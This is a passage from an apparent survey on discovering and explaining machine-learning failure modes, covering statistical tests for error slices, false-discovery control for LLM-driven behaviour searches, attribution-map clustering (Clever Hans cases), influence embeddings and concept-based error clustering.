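Some apparent mistakes are disagreements about what a description means. The researchers examined 40 comments that SemSlicer had selected but human annotators had not, and argued that 24 of them fit the description. Some of these mentioned "scripture" or "church" without naming Christianity. In a case study, a researcher asked for texts about gender and received many that merely contained a gendered pronoun. The researcher realized only after seeing the selection that they wanted texts about power imbalance between the sexes.

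The evaluation of SemSlicer tested each of its 26 groups separately at the 5% level. With that many tests, about one group would appear significantly different from the average by chance even if none were. A complete selection solves the zebra problem, but the developer must still correct for the number of groups.

### Do errors become more common as the description fits better?

A photograph taken at dusk fits "at night" only partly. GH-ESD, the method for object detectors by Zhang and colleagues, uses such differences of degree. It shows a vision-language model an object and asks whether the description applies. The score is

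c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

where z_yes and z_no are the raw values that the vision-language model gives to the words "yes" and "no" before converting them into probabilities. If z_yes is larger by 2, the score is 0.88.

If the description captures a real weakness, the detector should fail more often as the score rises. GH-ESD keeps the objects with a score above 0.5, sorts them by score, and moves a window along the list, fitting a straight line to the errors in each window. It accepts the description if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, meaning the error rate rises by more than 2 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in the score.

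The descriptions "dumpsters that look like trucks" and "suitcases that will not close" passed this test. GH-ESD rejected the description of very distant cars because errors didn't rise consistently with the score. Too few cars were heavily hidden by trees to accept or reject that description.

Taking the steepest slope brings back the selection problem, because a single window can pass the threshold by chance. For example, if a window holds five objects with scores from 0.90 to 0.94 and the detector fails only on the highest-scoring one, the slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold. Zhang and colleagues discard windows with fewer than about five objects, but a developer would want much larger ones. Their alternative version seems safer. It requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between score and error, with a p-value below 0.05, and they report that it remained stable when they corrected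 for the number of hypotheses. It recovered the failures their experts had described about as well as the steepest-slope version, with an F1 score of 0.78 compared with 0.77.

The test can also miss a weakness tied to a condition that is either present or absent. If the vision-language model gives every night photograph a score of about 0.99, the error rate can't rise with the score among those photographs. GH-ESD would then reject "at night" even if the detector failed on 60% of night scenes and 5% of day scenes. Still, on the experts' failures, the trend test had an F1 score 3.7% higher on average than a simple threshold on the error rate.

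### Comparing real properties with shuffled ones

JANUS, the procedure of Repantis and colleagues, deals with the number of candidates. It starts from a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as "the question is long", and divides the instances into a discovery half and a held-out half. For each property g, it calculates the *lift*,

lift(g) = error rate where g is true − error rate where g is false.

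JANUS makes *decoys* to estimate how large a lift can arise by chance. It shuffles a property's yes and no labels among the instances and leaves the model's errors where they are. A decoy has as many yes labels as the original property but no connection with the errors.

Suppose there are L real properties and K decoys. For a threshold τ, let R(τ) be the number of real properties whose lift is at least τ in either direction, and D(τ) the number of decoys that reach it. JANUS estimates the share of false findings among the real properties that pass as

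(L/K) · D(τ) / max(1, R(τ)).

Suppose there are 10 properties and 200 decoys, and six properties and 12 decoys have a lift of at least 25 points. Since 6% of the decoys reach this threshold, we would expect 6% of the 10 real properties, or about 0.6, to reach it by chance. That is 10% of the six that did. JANUS uses the lowest threshold for which this estimated share is at most 10%, then checks the selected properties on the held-out half. It confirms a property if its lift there has the same sign and is at least 10 points.

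Repantis and colleagues first tried this on a task where they knew what caused the difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to answer 160 questions by finding a code in a set of linked tables. For half of the questions, one table listed the project's code. For the other half, the model had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. It got 65% of the three-lookup questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the one-lookup questions. In one case, it gave the vendor as its answer, as if it had stopped after the first lookup.

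JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties:

| Property | Lift in the discovery half | Lift in the held-out half |
|---|---|---|
| Long chain | +67 points | +48 points |
| Long chain, and the question names a staff badge instead of the project | +55 | +42 |
| Both of these, with confusingly similar rows | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, with confusingly similar rows | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, in tables written as running text | +27 | +30 |
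| Needed rows near the end of the tables | −25 | −30 |

The first five all involve long chains, so they amount to one finding rather than five. They are also associations, and a confirmed association may not cause the errors.

JANUS confirmed no failure modes on two public benchmarks. The model got 66 of 150 questions wrong on MuSiQue, where the answer depends on combining several paragraphs, and none of seven properties passed the first stage. It got 59 of 115 wrong on LongBench v2, and none of 41 properties passed. SliceLine, an algorithm that searches combinations of properties for high error rates, found a group in LongBench v2 with an error rate of 93%. JANUS hadn't tested that combination of three properties, so its result doesn't show that the group was a false alarm. But a search through that many combinations can easily find one with a high error rate by chance.

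### Are the decoys needed?

Shuffling estimates a p-value, but for yes-or-no properties a developer can calculate it exactly. The standard correction for many p-values is the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, from 1995. The developer first chooses q, the acceptable *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of reported patterns that are not real. The procedure ranks the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is no more than q × r / L, and selects the properties ranked 1 to r.

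With ten properties and q = 0.10, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.028 and 0.2, the procedure selects three properties. Later ranks have looser limits because one false finding matters less among many real ones.

In the table-lookup audit, Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 0.10 selected the same six properties as JANUS, and it also selected none on the two benchmarks. To compare how often the two methods give false alarms, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that no property had a real connection to them. Both methods used the same check on held-out data.

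| Audit | Properties | Decoys | Any false pattern confirmed: JANUS | Any false pattern confirmed: Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookups | 10 | 200 | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 100 | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 100 | 8.5% | 1.4% |

JANUS gave more false alarms in every audit, most of all when it had many properties and few decoys. If a lift is so large that it arises by chance only once in 200 times, there is a 61% chance that none of 100 decoys will reach it, and JANUS would then estimate that there were no false findings. But if the 41 properties are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one will reach that lift by luck. In a separate run on LongBench v2, the rate of false confirmations fell from 8.4% to 3.7% when the number of decoys was raised from 100 to 1,000.

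Checking the results on the held-out half of the data removed most of the false alarms under both methods. Without that check, the false-alarm rates on LongBench v2 would have been 23.0% for JANUS and 4.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg. A developer testing a fixed list of properties has little reason to prefer decoys to the standard correction.

### What a small test set can't show

The lack of a confirmed pattern on the two benchmarks is weak evidence that the model has no weaknesses there. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same size in which one property raised the error rate from a baseline of 40%. When the increase was 15 percentage points, JANUS confirmed it in only 9.7% of simulations at MuSiQue's size and 3.8% at LongBench v2's. For JANUS to confirm it in 80% of simulations, the increase had to be about 36 points for MuSiQue and the table lookups and about 46 for LongBench v2,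 though a developer would care about much smaller increases.

Much of this loss of statistical power comes from searching for hypotheses. A developer who already has one hypothesis from an earlier project doesn't need to set aside half the data for discovery or correct for multiple tests, so all 160 questions can go into a single test at the 5% level. If half of the questions have the property, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 19 percentage points, by the usual normal approximation. This is a good reason to test only a few well-motivated hypotheses.

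Rare groups are harder still. Repantis and colleagues give an approximation for the number of held-out instances that a real pattern needs to pass their 10-point check:

n ≈ z² / (δ − c)² × [(p + δ)(1 − p − δ) / π + p(1 − p) / (1 − π)].

Here p is the error rate outside the group, δ is the true difference, c is the required minimum of 0.10, and π is the group's share of the data. For an 80% chance of passing, z is 0.84. With p = 0.40 and δ = 0.15, the test needs about 280 held-out instances if the group makes up half of the data. If the group makes up 5%, the test needs about 1,470, of which about 74 belong to the group. These counts don't include the data for the discovery half.

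Collecting more data won't help a pattern pass if its true difference is smaller than the required minimum. With enough data, a pattern with a true difference of 5 points will almost always fail the 10-point check, because the measured difference settles near 5. By choosing the minimum, a developer decides which weaknesses are too small to report.

### When a language model does the searching

The methods so far test a list of hypotheses on a fixed dataset. A language model can also generate new hypotheses, write questions to explore them, and use the answers to choose what to try next. Such a search can produce any number of plausible claims.

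In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how many such claims are true. They allowed five search methods the same number of questions. The simplest method asks the tested model to describe its own behaviour, and the most elaborate is an agent that runs several rounds of questions and keeps a research log. None uses a statistical test. One task was to find kinds of pattern that an image model completes symmetrically at a rate above or below 90%. The other four tasks concerned habits, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English, rather than clear failures.

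Madras and colleagues then tested each claim with 100 new questions. They found false discovery rates between 0.4 and 0.95, so in the worst case nearly all the reported patterns were false. The rates depended heavily on the task. The research-log agent's rate was 0.14 when it looked for topics on which a model avoids hedging words, but 0.71 when it looked for biases in how an image model draws right-handed people.

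They couldn't know for certain which claims were true, so they estimated the share of false ones from the p-values of the new tests. Real patterns mostly give p-values near 0, whereas false ones give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. About half of the false claims should therefore have p-values above 0.5, so doubling the share of all p-values that are above 0.5 gives an estimate of the share of claims that are false.

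The first claim about GPT-image-2 in the symmetry task was that it had trouble with many complicated patterns, including mazes, snowflakes and arrangements of several characters. It succeeded in 99 of 100 new attempts at such patterns. Another search found a narrower weakness in patterns made of characters stacked vertically on a white background, where the model completed only 70 of 100. The first claim had included arrangements of several characters, so a description can fail a test because it is too broad, even though it covers a real weakness.

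### Evidence that can accumulate

Ordinary p-values don't suit this kind of search, because an agent that keeps asking questions until a p-value falls below 0.05 will eventually succeed by chance. Madras and colleagues therefore use *e-values*. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesised pattern doesn't exist.

It works like a bet. Someone starts with $1 and bets that the pattern is real, at odds that give no expected profit if it isn't. Ending up with $50 is then strong evidence for the pattern. One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is

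E = κ p^(κ − 1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.71. After another round of questions, the agent multiplies the new e-value by the old one, as if it had bet all its winnings again. Two rounds with a p-value of 0.01 give 25. The product is still a valid e-value even if the agent used the first result to decide whether to continue.

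A rule called eBH plays the part of Benjamini–Hochberg. It ranks the K hypotheses by e-value, largest first, and finds the largest k for which

k × E_k / K ≥ 1/α,

where E_k is the k-th largest e-value and α is the permitted false discovery rate. It reports the first k hypotheses. Suppose that K is 10 and α is 0.1, so the left side must be at least 10. If the four largest e-values are 60, 55, 40 and 8, the left side is 6, 11, 12 and 3.2. The rule reports three patterns. The guarantee holds even if the hypotheses overlap, as "snowflakes" and "complicated patterns" do. It applies to the average over many searches, so a single search can still have a higher share of false findings.

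K has to be fixed before the search starts. If the agent might test 20 hypotheses, the developer must use K = 20, even if the agent ends up testing only ten. In the example, this halves the values, so none reaches 10 and the rule yields no findings.

DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. To make this valid, it limits how the evidence can influence the search. It stops testing a hypothesis after three rounds, or sooner if the e-value reaches 50. In the main version, the language model that chooses the next hypothesis is told only whether each earlier e-value is low, middling or high, and is never shown the tested model's answers. The guarantee also assumes that no false hypothesis reaches an e-value of 50, which had a probability of about 97% on average in these experiments.

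### What control costs

Adding eBH to the five unguarded searches brought their false discovery rates down to around the permitted 0.1. The searches also found 36% fewer true patterns on average, partly because half of the questions were now used for testing. The table shows the average number of patterns each method reported per search, followed by the number that passed the new tests.

| Method | Text tasks: reported / passed | Image tasks: reported / passed |
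|---|---|---|
| Tested model describes itself | 7.5 / 1.0 | 8.1 / 3.6 |
| Research-log agent | 7.5 / 4.0 | 8.1 / 3.5 |
| Research-log agent with eBH | 3.2 / 3.0 | 2.7 / 2.4 |
| Separate e-value threshold for each hypothesis | 8.4 / 7.9 | 6.1 / 5.9 |
| DISCO | 7.4 / 7.1 | 7.1 / 6.9 |

DISCO found more true patterns than even the agent without statistical control, so such control doesn't always reduce the number found. Collecting evidence one hypothesis at a time and dropping weak hypotheses early seems to make better use of the questions. The simpler method, which sets a separate threshold for each hypothesis, did about as well, although it doesn't correct for the number of hypotheses. In a simulation where real patterns were rare, however, that method exceeded the permitted false discovery rate and DISCO did not.

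These counts don't show how much the patterns differed from one another. For instance, good results on circles and on squares could count as two discoveries. The same language model also wrote the questions for the new tests, so a pattern that passed them may not appear when people phrase their requests differently.

The symmetry task shows most clearly that a cautious method can miss true patterns. DISCO found about one true pattern per search, and hardly anything it reported was false. The unguarded research-log agent found 2.25 true patterns among 7.5 claims. The longer list may suit a developer who can check eight claims in an afternoon, but probably not one who would spend a month collecting data and retraining for each claim.

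A strict threshold and a small test set can together hide a serious but rare failure. For groups like Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' untreated patients with collapsed lungs, missing a weakness does far more harm than raising a false alarm. A hospital could use a loose threshold to choose which suspected weaknesses to investigate, then collect new cases that fit each description, regardless of whether the model was right about them. In the earlier calculation, testing a group that made up 5% of the data took about 1,470 held-out instances. If the developer collects matching cases until they make up half of the test set, about 280 instances in total are enough.

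## Does a cluster explain why the model fails?

Suppose a driver-assistance detector misses 40 of 100 stop signs in snowy test photographs and 5 of 100 in other weather. A clustering algorithm puts most of the snowy misses into one group. A developer who looks at the group might make any of three claims:

- These errors look alike.
- The detector misses stop signs more often in snow.
- Snow makes the detector miss stop signs.

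Vectors that lie close together are evidence only that the errors look alike. To show that the detector does worse in snow, the developer needs its error rate on a fair sample of snowy signs, preferably from held-out data. To show that snow causes the misses, the developer needs to know what the detector would have done with the same sign on the same street without the snow, which ordinary test sets don't include.

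"Snow" is also too vague to be a cause. It can cover the sign, or it can reduce the contrast of the whole scene. Snowy photographs may also be so rare in the training data that the detector never learned to pick out a sign on a white street. Each explanation would produce the same cluster and the same high error rate on new snowy photographs. They differ in what should happen when somebody changes the image or the training set:

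| Change | If snow covers the signs | If contrast is too low | If snowy scenes are rare in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the snow off the signs only | Most misses disappear | Little changes | Little changes |
| Raise the contrast of the photographs | Little changes | Most misses disappear | Little changes |
| Retrain with snowy photographs of clean, clearly visible signs | Little changes | Little changes | Most misses disappear |

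Real results would be less clear, because uncovering a sign also makes it stand out more. The explanations can also be true together. The detector may miss covered signs because its training data included few of them. In that case, the covering explains which signs it misses, and the shortage of examples explains why it didn't learn to detect them.

Most clustering methods group images by how they look and which errors the model made on them. A few instead group instances by what the model relied on to make its predictions, which should bring the clusters closer to the causes of its errors.

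### Clustering the explanations instead of the images

An *attribution map* gives each part of an input a score that estimates how much it contributed to the model's output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters these maps. They compute them by starting from the model's output score and passing it back layer by layer. If neuron i contributed zᵢⱼ to neuron j in the next layer, and neuron j has the score Rⱼ, then neuron i receives

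Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

If a neuron has a score of 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, it passes 7.5 back to the first input and 2.5 to the second. This preserves the total score, so the scores of all the pixels add up to the model's output.

SpRAy then works as follows.

1. Compute a map for every image of one class, including those the model got right.
2. Shrink each map to a grid of, for example, 20 × 20 cells, adding up the scores within each cell.
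3. Build a similarity graph by linking each map to its nearest neighbours. Let W be the matrix with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair.
4. Apply *spectral clustering*. Let D be the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links, and compute the eigenvalues of L = D − W.
5. If there are signs of separate clusters, inspect their images and maps. A t-SNE view can help, though its distances are unreliable.

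The user can estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of L. If the graph consists of four unconnected pieces, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. Real maps seldom separate so cleanly, so the user counts the few eigenvalues near zero that come before a jump, which Lapuschkin and colleagues call an eigengap. The eigenvectors for these small eigenvalues give each map new coordinates, and an algorithm such as k-means can then cluster the maps by these coordinates. In their experiments, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a version of L that adjusts for how many links each map has.

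### A horse classifier that looked for a copyright tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried this on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. One classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image. SpRAy found four groups among the classifier's maps for horses. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other surroundings of a riding contest in another, and a copyright tag near the bottom of the picture in the remaining two. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag because they came from the same horse-themed website.

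An error map would have missed this, because the classifier got the tagged horses right. The tag was as common in the test photographs as in the training set, so relying on it improved the score. The classifier's average precision on horses was 80.5%, compared with 81.6% for a neural network that ignored the tag. Across all 20 classes, the network was ahead by 12 points on average. A developer comparing the two models class by class would have investigated birds, dogs and sheep, where the gaps were large, rather than horses.

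Clustering the photographs themselves didn't separate the tagged ones, and neither did clustering the network's maps. The tagged photographs formed clusters only in the maps of the model that used the tag, as one would hope from a method that groups predictions by the reasons for them.

The best evidence that the tag mattered came from editing the images. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier called it a horse. Researchers call such a model a *Clever Hans* predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it.

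People had already found the tag by inspecting maps one at a time, so finding it again was a successful test of SpRAy. SpRAy also found something new in the neural network. The team had made the photographs square by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes, this padding usually produced strips of plain blue, which the network had learned to use. Manual inspection of maps from all 20 classes had missed this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

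The horse example also shows that one fault can produce more than one cluster, so counting clusters can overcount faults. The tag appeared in two clusters, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, presumably because it covers different cells of the grid once both formats are shrunk to the same square.

### The 2026 reproduction

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under harder conditions. They built most of their datasets from 1,000 images, with a spurious cue that agreed with the correct answer in 98% of cases. In one dataset, the classifier had to tell dark squares from bright ones, but background brightness nearly always predicted the answer. The classifier scored 97.5% on validation images with the same correlation and 51.1% on a test set without it.

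Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy to find the few images, ten in each class, in which cue and answer disagreed. The table shows how many images SpRAy's clusters assigned to each of these small groups and how many of those belonged there, calculated from the study's reported accuracies.

| Task | Cue | Correct in one class | Correct in the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Background brightness | 10 of 10 | 9 of 11 |
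| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 6 of 30 | 7 of 12 |
| Healthy tissue or cancer | Colour cast of a hospital's images | No usable group | 8 of 11 |
| Blond or not | Sex | No usable group | No usable group |

Even 6 of 30 is ten times the share expected in a random selection, so the maps held some information about the watermark. But someone looking at those 30 faces would struggle to guess what they were supposed to have in common. Group size wasn't the only obstacle. On images of ovarian follicles, where the cue was size and both small groups had more than 100 members, 76% and 63% of SpRAy's assignments were correct. Many of the follicles were close to the threshold between small and large.

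Sometimes SpRAy grouped images by features that the researchers hadn't intended, such as a black bar across some tissue images or the background colour in images of faces. The classifiers may have used these features. In that sample of tissue images, the black bar appeared only on healthy tissue, so a classifier could have used it just as well as the colour cast. Delzer and Bender had no labels for such features, so they couldn't check whether the classifiers used them.

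Even these results took a lot of manual work. Standard clustering algorithms applied to the spectral coordinates almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers tried many settings and network layers and then outlined clusters by hand on t-SNE and UMAP maps. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could do the same. They also couldn't judge a set of attribution maps by its appearance, because maps that looked sensible sometimes clustered badly and maps that looked poor sometimes clustered well.

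The test was stricter than the original. Every face had a watermark that varied only in opacity, whereas a horse photograph either had the tag or didn't. The groups SpRAy had to find were also smaller: a fiftieth of their class, compared with a fifth of the horses for the tagged photographs. The study is good evidence that SpRAy is unreliable for faint cues and tiny groups, but weaker evidence about obvious, common cues.

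### Can the maps be trusted?

SpRAy assumes that attribution maps reflect what the model used. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that verifiably relied on a planted cue and tested three types of explanation, including attribution maps. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know the cue in advance, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps could also suggest that a model relied on a cue when it did not. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. The answer probably depends on the explanation method and on how researchers measure success.

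A model's maps can even be made wrong on purpose. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) cites work in which researchers manipulated models so that the maps could show almost anything while the predictions stayed the same.

Even an accurate map shows only where the important pixels are. If the maps of the missed stop signs all highlight the sign, the model could have missed the signs because they were covered or because they had too little contrast.

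### Grouping errors by the training examples behind them

Instead of asking which pixels mattered, a developer can ask which training examples did. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, call a slice coherent if its errors are "wrong for the same reason", and they define the reason in terms of the training data. The *influence* of a training example z′ on a test instance z is an estimate of how much the loss on z would change if the developer removed z′ and retrained the model:

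I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient, which measures how the loss on z responds to a small change in each model parameter. H is a matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the average loss curves around the trained model. A positive influence means that z′ helps the model on z, since removing it would raise the loss there, and a negative influence means that z′ hurts.

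A full list of influences has one entry for every training example. Wang and colleagues therefore compress each gradient into an *influence embedding*, usually of 100 numbers. The dot product of two embeddings approximates the influence. For example, if a missed stop sign has the two-number embedding (2, 1), a training photograph with the embedding (1, 2) has an influence of 2 + 2 = 4 and helps. One with (−3, 1) has an influence of −6 + 1 = −5 and does harm. Missed signs with similar embeddings have similar lists of helpful and harmful training photographs, and k-means puts them in the same cluster. For each cluster, the method lists its *opponents*, the training examples that do the most harm to the cluster as a whole.

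It helps to look at a simplified case that Wang and colleagues work out, in which only the last layer counts and H plays no part. Two instances then tend to share a cluster if

(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) · xᵀx′

is large, where x is the last-layer vector, y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and p holds the predicted probabilities. Suppose the vehicle classifier gives a night bus a 20% chance of being a bus and an 80% chance of being a lorry. Then y − p is (0.8, −0.8). For another bus with the same prediction, the first product is 1.28. For a lorry mistaken for a bus with equal confidence it is −1.28, and for a bus correctly recognised with 95% confidence it is only 0.08. The formula therefore separates the two directions of confusion without a setting like Domino's γ.

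But in this simplified case, "the same reason" means the same kind of mistake and similar last-layer vectors, which earlier methods also used. A bus that is too dark and a bus that is too dirty could still share a cluster. In several experiments, Wang and colleagues include gradients from other layers, which adds information about how the model arrived at its answer.

The method did well on benchmarks with planted weaknesses. On a test with 1,235 models, it beat Domino in eight of nine combinations of data and error type. On a subset of SpotCheck's synthetic pictures, it found 91% of the weaknesses, while PlaneSpot found 85%. However, 15% of its groups were false, compared with 7% of PlaneSpot's.

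### Snakes, clocks and X-rays

In one slice from ImageNet, a standard image network often got both vine snakes and analogue clocks wrong. The opponents that Wang and colleagues show for this slice come from various classes, but all contain a clock hand. Their explanation is that the network confuses clock hands with snakes. Grouping images by appearance alone would probably not have suggested this link, but the explanation is still a guess based on a few pictures, and nobody tested it by erasing the clock hands.

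On AG News, a set of short news articles in four categories, nine slices with a combined accuracy of 3% contained over 90% of the model's errors. In one slice, the model labelled 45 business articles "world", perhaps because they mention countries. The slice contains no correctly classified articles, so it can't show whether business articles that name a country are harder than others. Another slice held articles that the dataset labels "science and technology" but the model labelled "business", such as one on Intel's profits. The dataset's labels may be wrong here.

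In the third case, Wang and colleagues planted the cause themselves. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray of one age group, mid-puberty, and left the test X-rays unchanged. The worst slice in each run consisted of X-rays from that group, and about 80% of its opponents were training images with the planted cue. However, the cue was in every mid-puberty training image and no others, so it is equally true that about 80% of the opponents were mid-puberty images. That is still a useful warning, because training images of a class normally help with test images of the same class. A developer would then have to look at the opponents and notice the cue, which is easy for the tag but may not be for the blur.

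Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to work out which feature of the opponents is responsible, and that the test data must contain the type of error in question. Influence also can't identify missing training data. If the detector misses signs in snow because its training set had almost no snowy streets, the missing photographs can't appear in a list of harmful training photographs. The influence values are also estimates, because H is too large to compute in full for a modern network.

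### Grouping errors by predicted concepts

CB-SLICE (Konforti and colleagues, 2026) works on *concept bottleneck models*, which predict concepts such as "medium size" or "lake in the background" and then compute their answer from those concepts alone. It groups errors by the predicted concepts. Because the answer depends only on these concepts, changing one and recomputing the answer is a real intervention on the model.

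The method first looks for concepts that have a strong effect on the answer. If the model gives a concept the probability c, the concept's score is

T = (1 − c) · KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + c · KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ),

where ŷ is the original distribution over the answers, ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the distributions after setting the concept to absent or present, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a bird classifier gives "medium size" a probability of 0.8 and "waterbird" a probability of 60%. With the concept set to absent, "waterbird" drops to 20%, a divergence of 0.33. With the concept set to present, it rises to 70%, a divergence of 0.02. The score is 0.2 × 0.33 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 0.08.

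CB-SLICE averages the scores over the errors in each class and keeps the highest-ranking concepts. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to the model's predictions of these concepts, using only the errors. Extra terms in the objective favour clusters whose members share both the true concepts and the predicted ones. Finally, it describes each cluster by the concepts that, if changed, would most alter an image's membership.

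This lets the developer distinguish two kinds of failure that need different repairs. In some clusters, the model gets a concept wrong. For example, when adding two handwritten digits, it read a 3 on the right as a 2 and gave 5 instead of 6. In others, all the listed concepts are correct, but their combination was rare in training. Konforti and colleagues coloured 90% of the images of two 1s red, and the model failed on the others even though it recognised both digits.

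A cluster can also correct an explanation that seems obvious. Bird classifiers are known to struggle with land birds in front of water, but the water alone doesn't seem to explain the errors, since the model classified about 80% of these birds correctly. In one cluster of failures, the model had also wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the training data were waterbirds. The water and the mistaken size apparently misled the model together.

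A concept that describes a cluster explains why an image belongs to it, but doesn't necessarily cause the cluster's errors. The score T doesn't compare the prediction with the true concept, and it gives little weight to confident mistakes. If the bird isn't medium-sized but the model is 99% sure that it is, T gives the effect of setting the concept to absent a weight of only 1%. A more direct test would set the concept to its true value and check whether the final answer becomes correct, which is easy with this kind of model.

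The method also depends on the list of concepts. If the list includes "snow" but not "snow on the sign", the developer will learn only that snow matters. A developer who trains a concept bottleneck model to investigate an existing detector learns primarily about the new model, which may fail for different reasons than the detector.

### Events, categories, modes and repairs

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, separate four things that researchers tend to mix up when they discuss the failures of language models. The distinction works for the stop signs as well:

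| Level | Language model | Stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Failure event | One wrong sum | One missed sign |
| Taxonomy category | "Computation error" | "Stop signs in snow" |
| Latent failure mode | Perhaps losing track of carried digits | Perhaps signs covered by snow |
| Intervention | Let the model run Python code | Add training photographs |

A clustering algorithm groups failures into categories. The number of categories, such as the 17 in ErrorAtlas, depends partly on how finely the researchers choose to divide the failures. Each category is meant to capture an underlying kind of failure, called a latent mode. Arbuzov and colleagues say that nobody can observe these modes directly, and that nobody has measured how well the categories match them.

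One intervention often reduces several categories of error. Giving a model a Python interpreter can prevent mistakes in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and dates. In one study that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, letting a model write programs raised its score on a set of difficult sums from 20.1% to 61.5%, and the remaining errors came from misunderstanding the problem. In another, feedback from running code helped with syntax errors but not with faulty logic.

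These results show that the categories reflect real differences between mistakes, since a repair aimed at one kind left another in place. They don't identify the latent mode, because an interpreter replaces the model's own arithmetic and so corrects the errors whether the model fails to carry a digit or gets 7 × 8 wrong.

### What would support a causal claim

A developer who thinks that covered signs cause the misses could edit the 100 snowy photographs to clear the signs and change nothing else. Suppose the misses fall from 40 to 10. Retouching may affect the detector, so the developer should also remove an equally large patch of snow from a wall or a parked car. If this leaves 38 misses, the snow on the signs accounts for most of the misses. Adding snow to signs in summer photographs should then produce new ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested the copyright tag both ways, by removing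 it from some images and adding it to others.

The edit should change one recognisable thing and keep the picture realistic. A changed answer isn't enough by itself, because neural networks can also change their answer after tiny alterations that look like random noise, and these don't show which concepts the model uses.

Delzer and Bender used a program to search for such edits. It makes small, realistic changes to an image until the classifier's prediction changes. In a photo of a person who isn't smiling, it might alter the mouth, which would be reassuring, or only make the watermark bolder, which would show that the classifier relies on the watermark. Nobody has to suspect the watermark beforehand, but a person still has to recognise what changed.

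Another test is to remove the cue from the model's internal representation, much as Ahn and colleagues removed grass from the vectors of their training images. Anders and colleagues don't leave the direction of the cue empty but fill in the value of a typical image without it. They estimate that direction, v, scale it to length 1, and replace the vector a of each image by

a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v,

where z is the average vector of images without the cue. If v is (1, 0), z is (1, 3) and an image has the vector (5, 2), the result is (1, 2). If the model then stops making the errors in question, the cue was probably involved. If a legitimate feature lies partly in the same direction, though, the operation damages that too, and the result is harder to interpret.

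Retraining tests explanations that involve the training data. The method of Anders and colleagues can add the cue to training images of every class, so that it no longer predicts the class. Delzer and Bender generated images that changed the cue but kept the correct class, then fine-tuned their classifiers on them. Average accuracy across the four combinations of cue and class rose from 51.1% to 94.5% for the squares and from 51.3% to 79.6% for the smiling faces. In one version of the tissue dataset, accuracy stayed at 75.4%.

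Such gains suggest that the cue caused the failures, but extra training images can help for other reasons. For the stop signs, the developer could train one copy of the detector with 1,000 additional snowy photographs and another with 1,000 taken in other weather. If only the first copy improves on snowy signs, a shortage of snowy training photographs is a likely cause. The developer should train each copy several times, since results vary from run to run.

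None of these tests can show whether a feature is spurious. Anders and colleagues note that the answer often depends on what experts expect of the model. For example, the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water around them. Relying on water works well for photographs of harbours, but the classifier classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

### Acting without knowing the cause

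Developers can often act without knowing the cause. If the detector reliably misses 40% of stop signs in snow, switching it off in snowy weather makes sense whatever the reason. Collecting more photographs taken in snow is a reasonable first fix to try, and if it fails, scarce data were probably not the main problem.

A team choosing between repairs can likewise compare how many failures each would prevent. Arbuzov and colleagues describe multiplying each category's share of the failures by the fraction of that category the repair removes, then adding the results. Suppose computation errors make up 30% of a language model's failures, mistakes with dates 10% and badly formatted answers 20%. A code interpreter that prevents 80% of the computation errors and half of the date errors would remove 29% of all failures, while a tool that guarantees correct formatting would remove 20%. The team can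 choose the interpreter without knowing why the model miscalculates, provided it has measured these effects on its own tasks.

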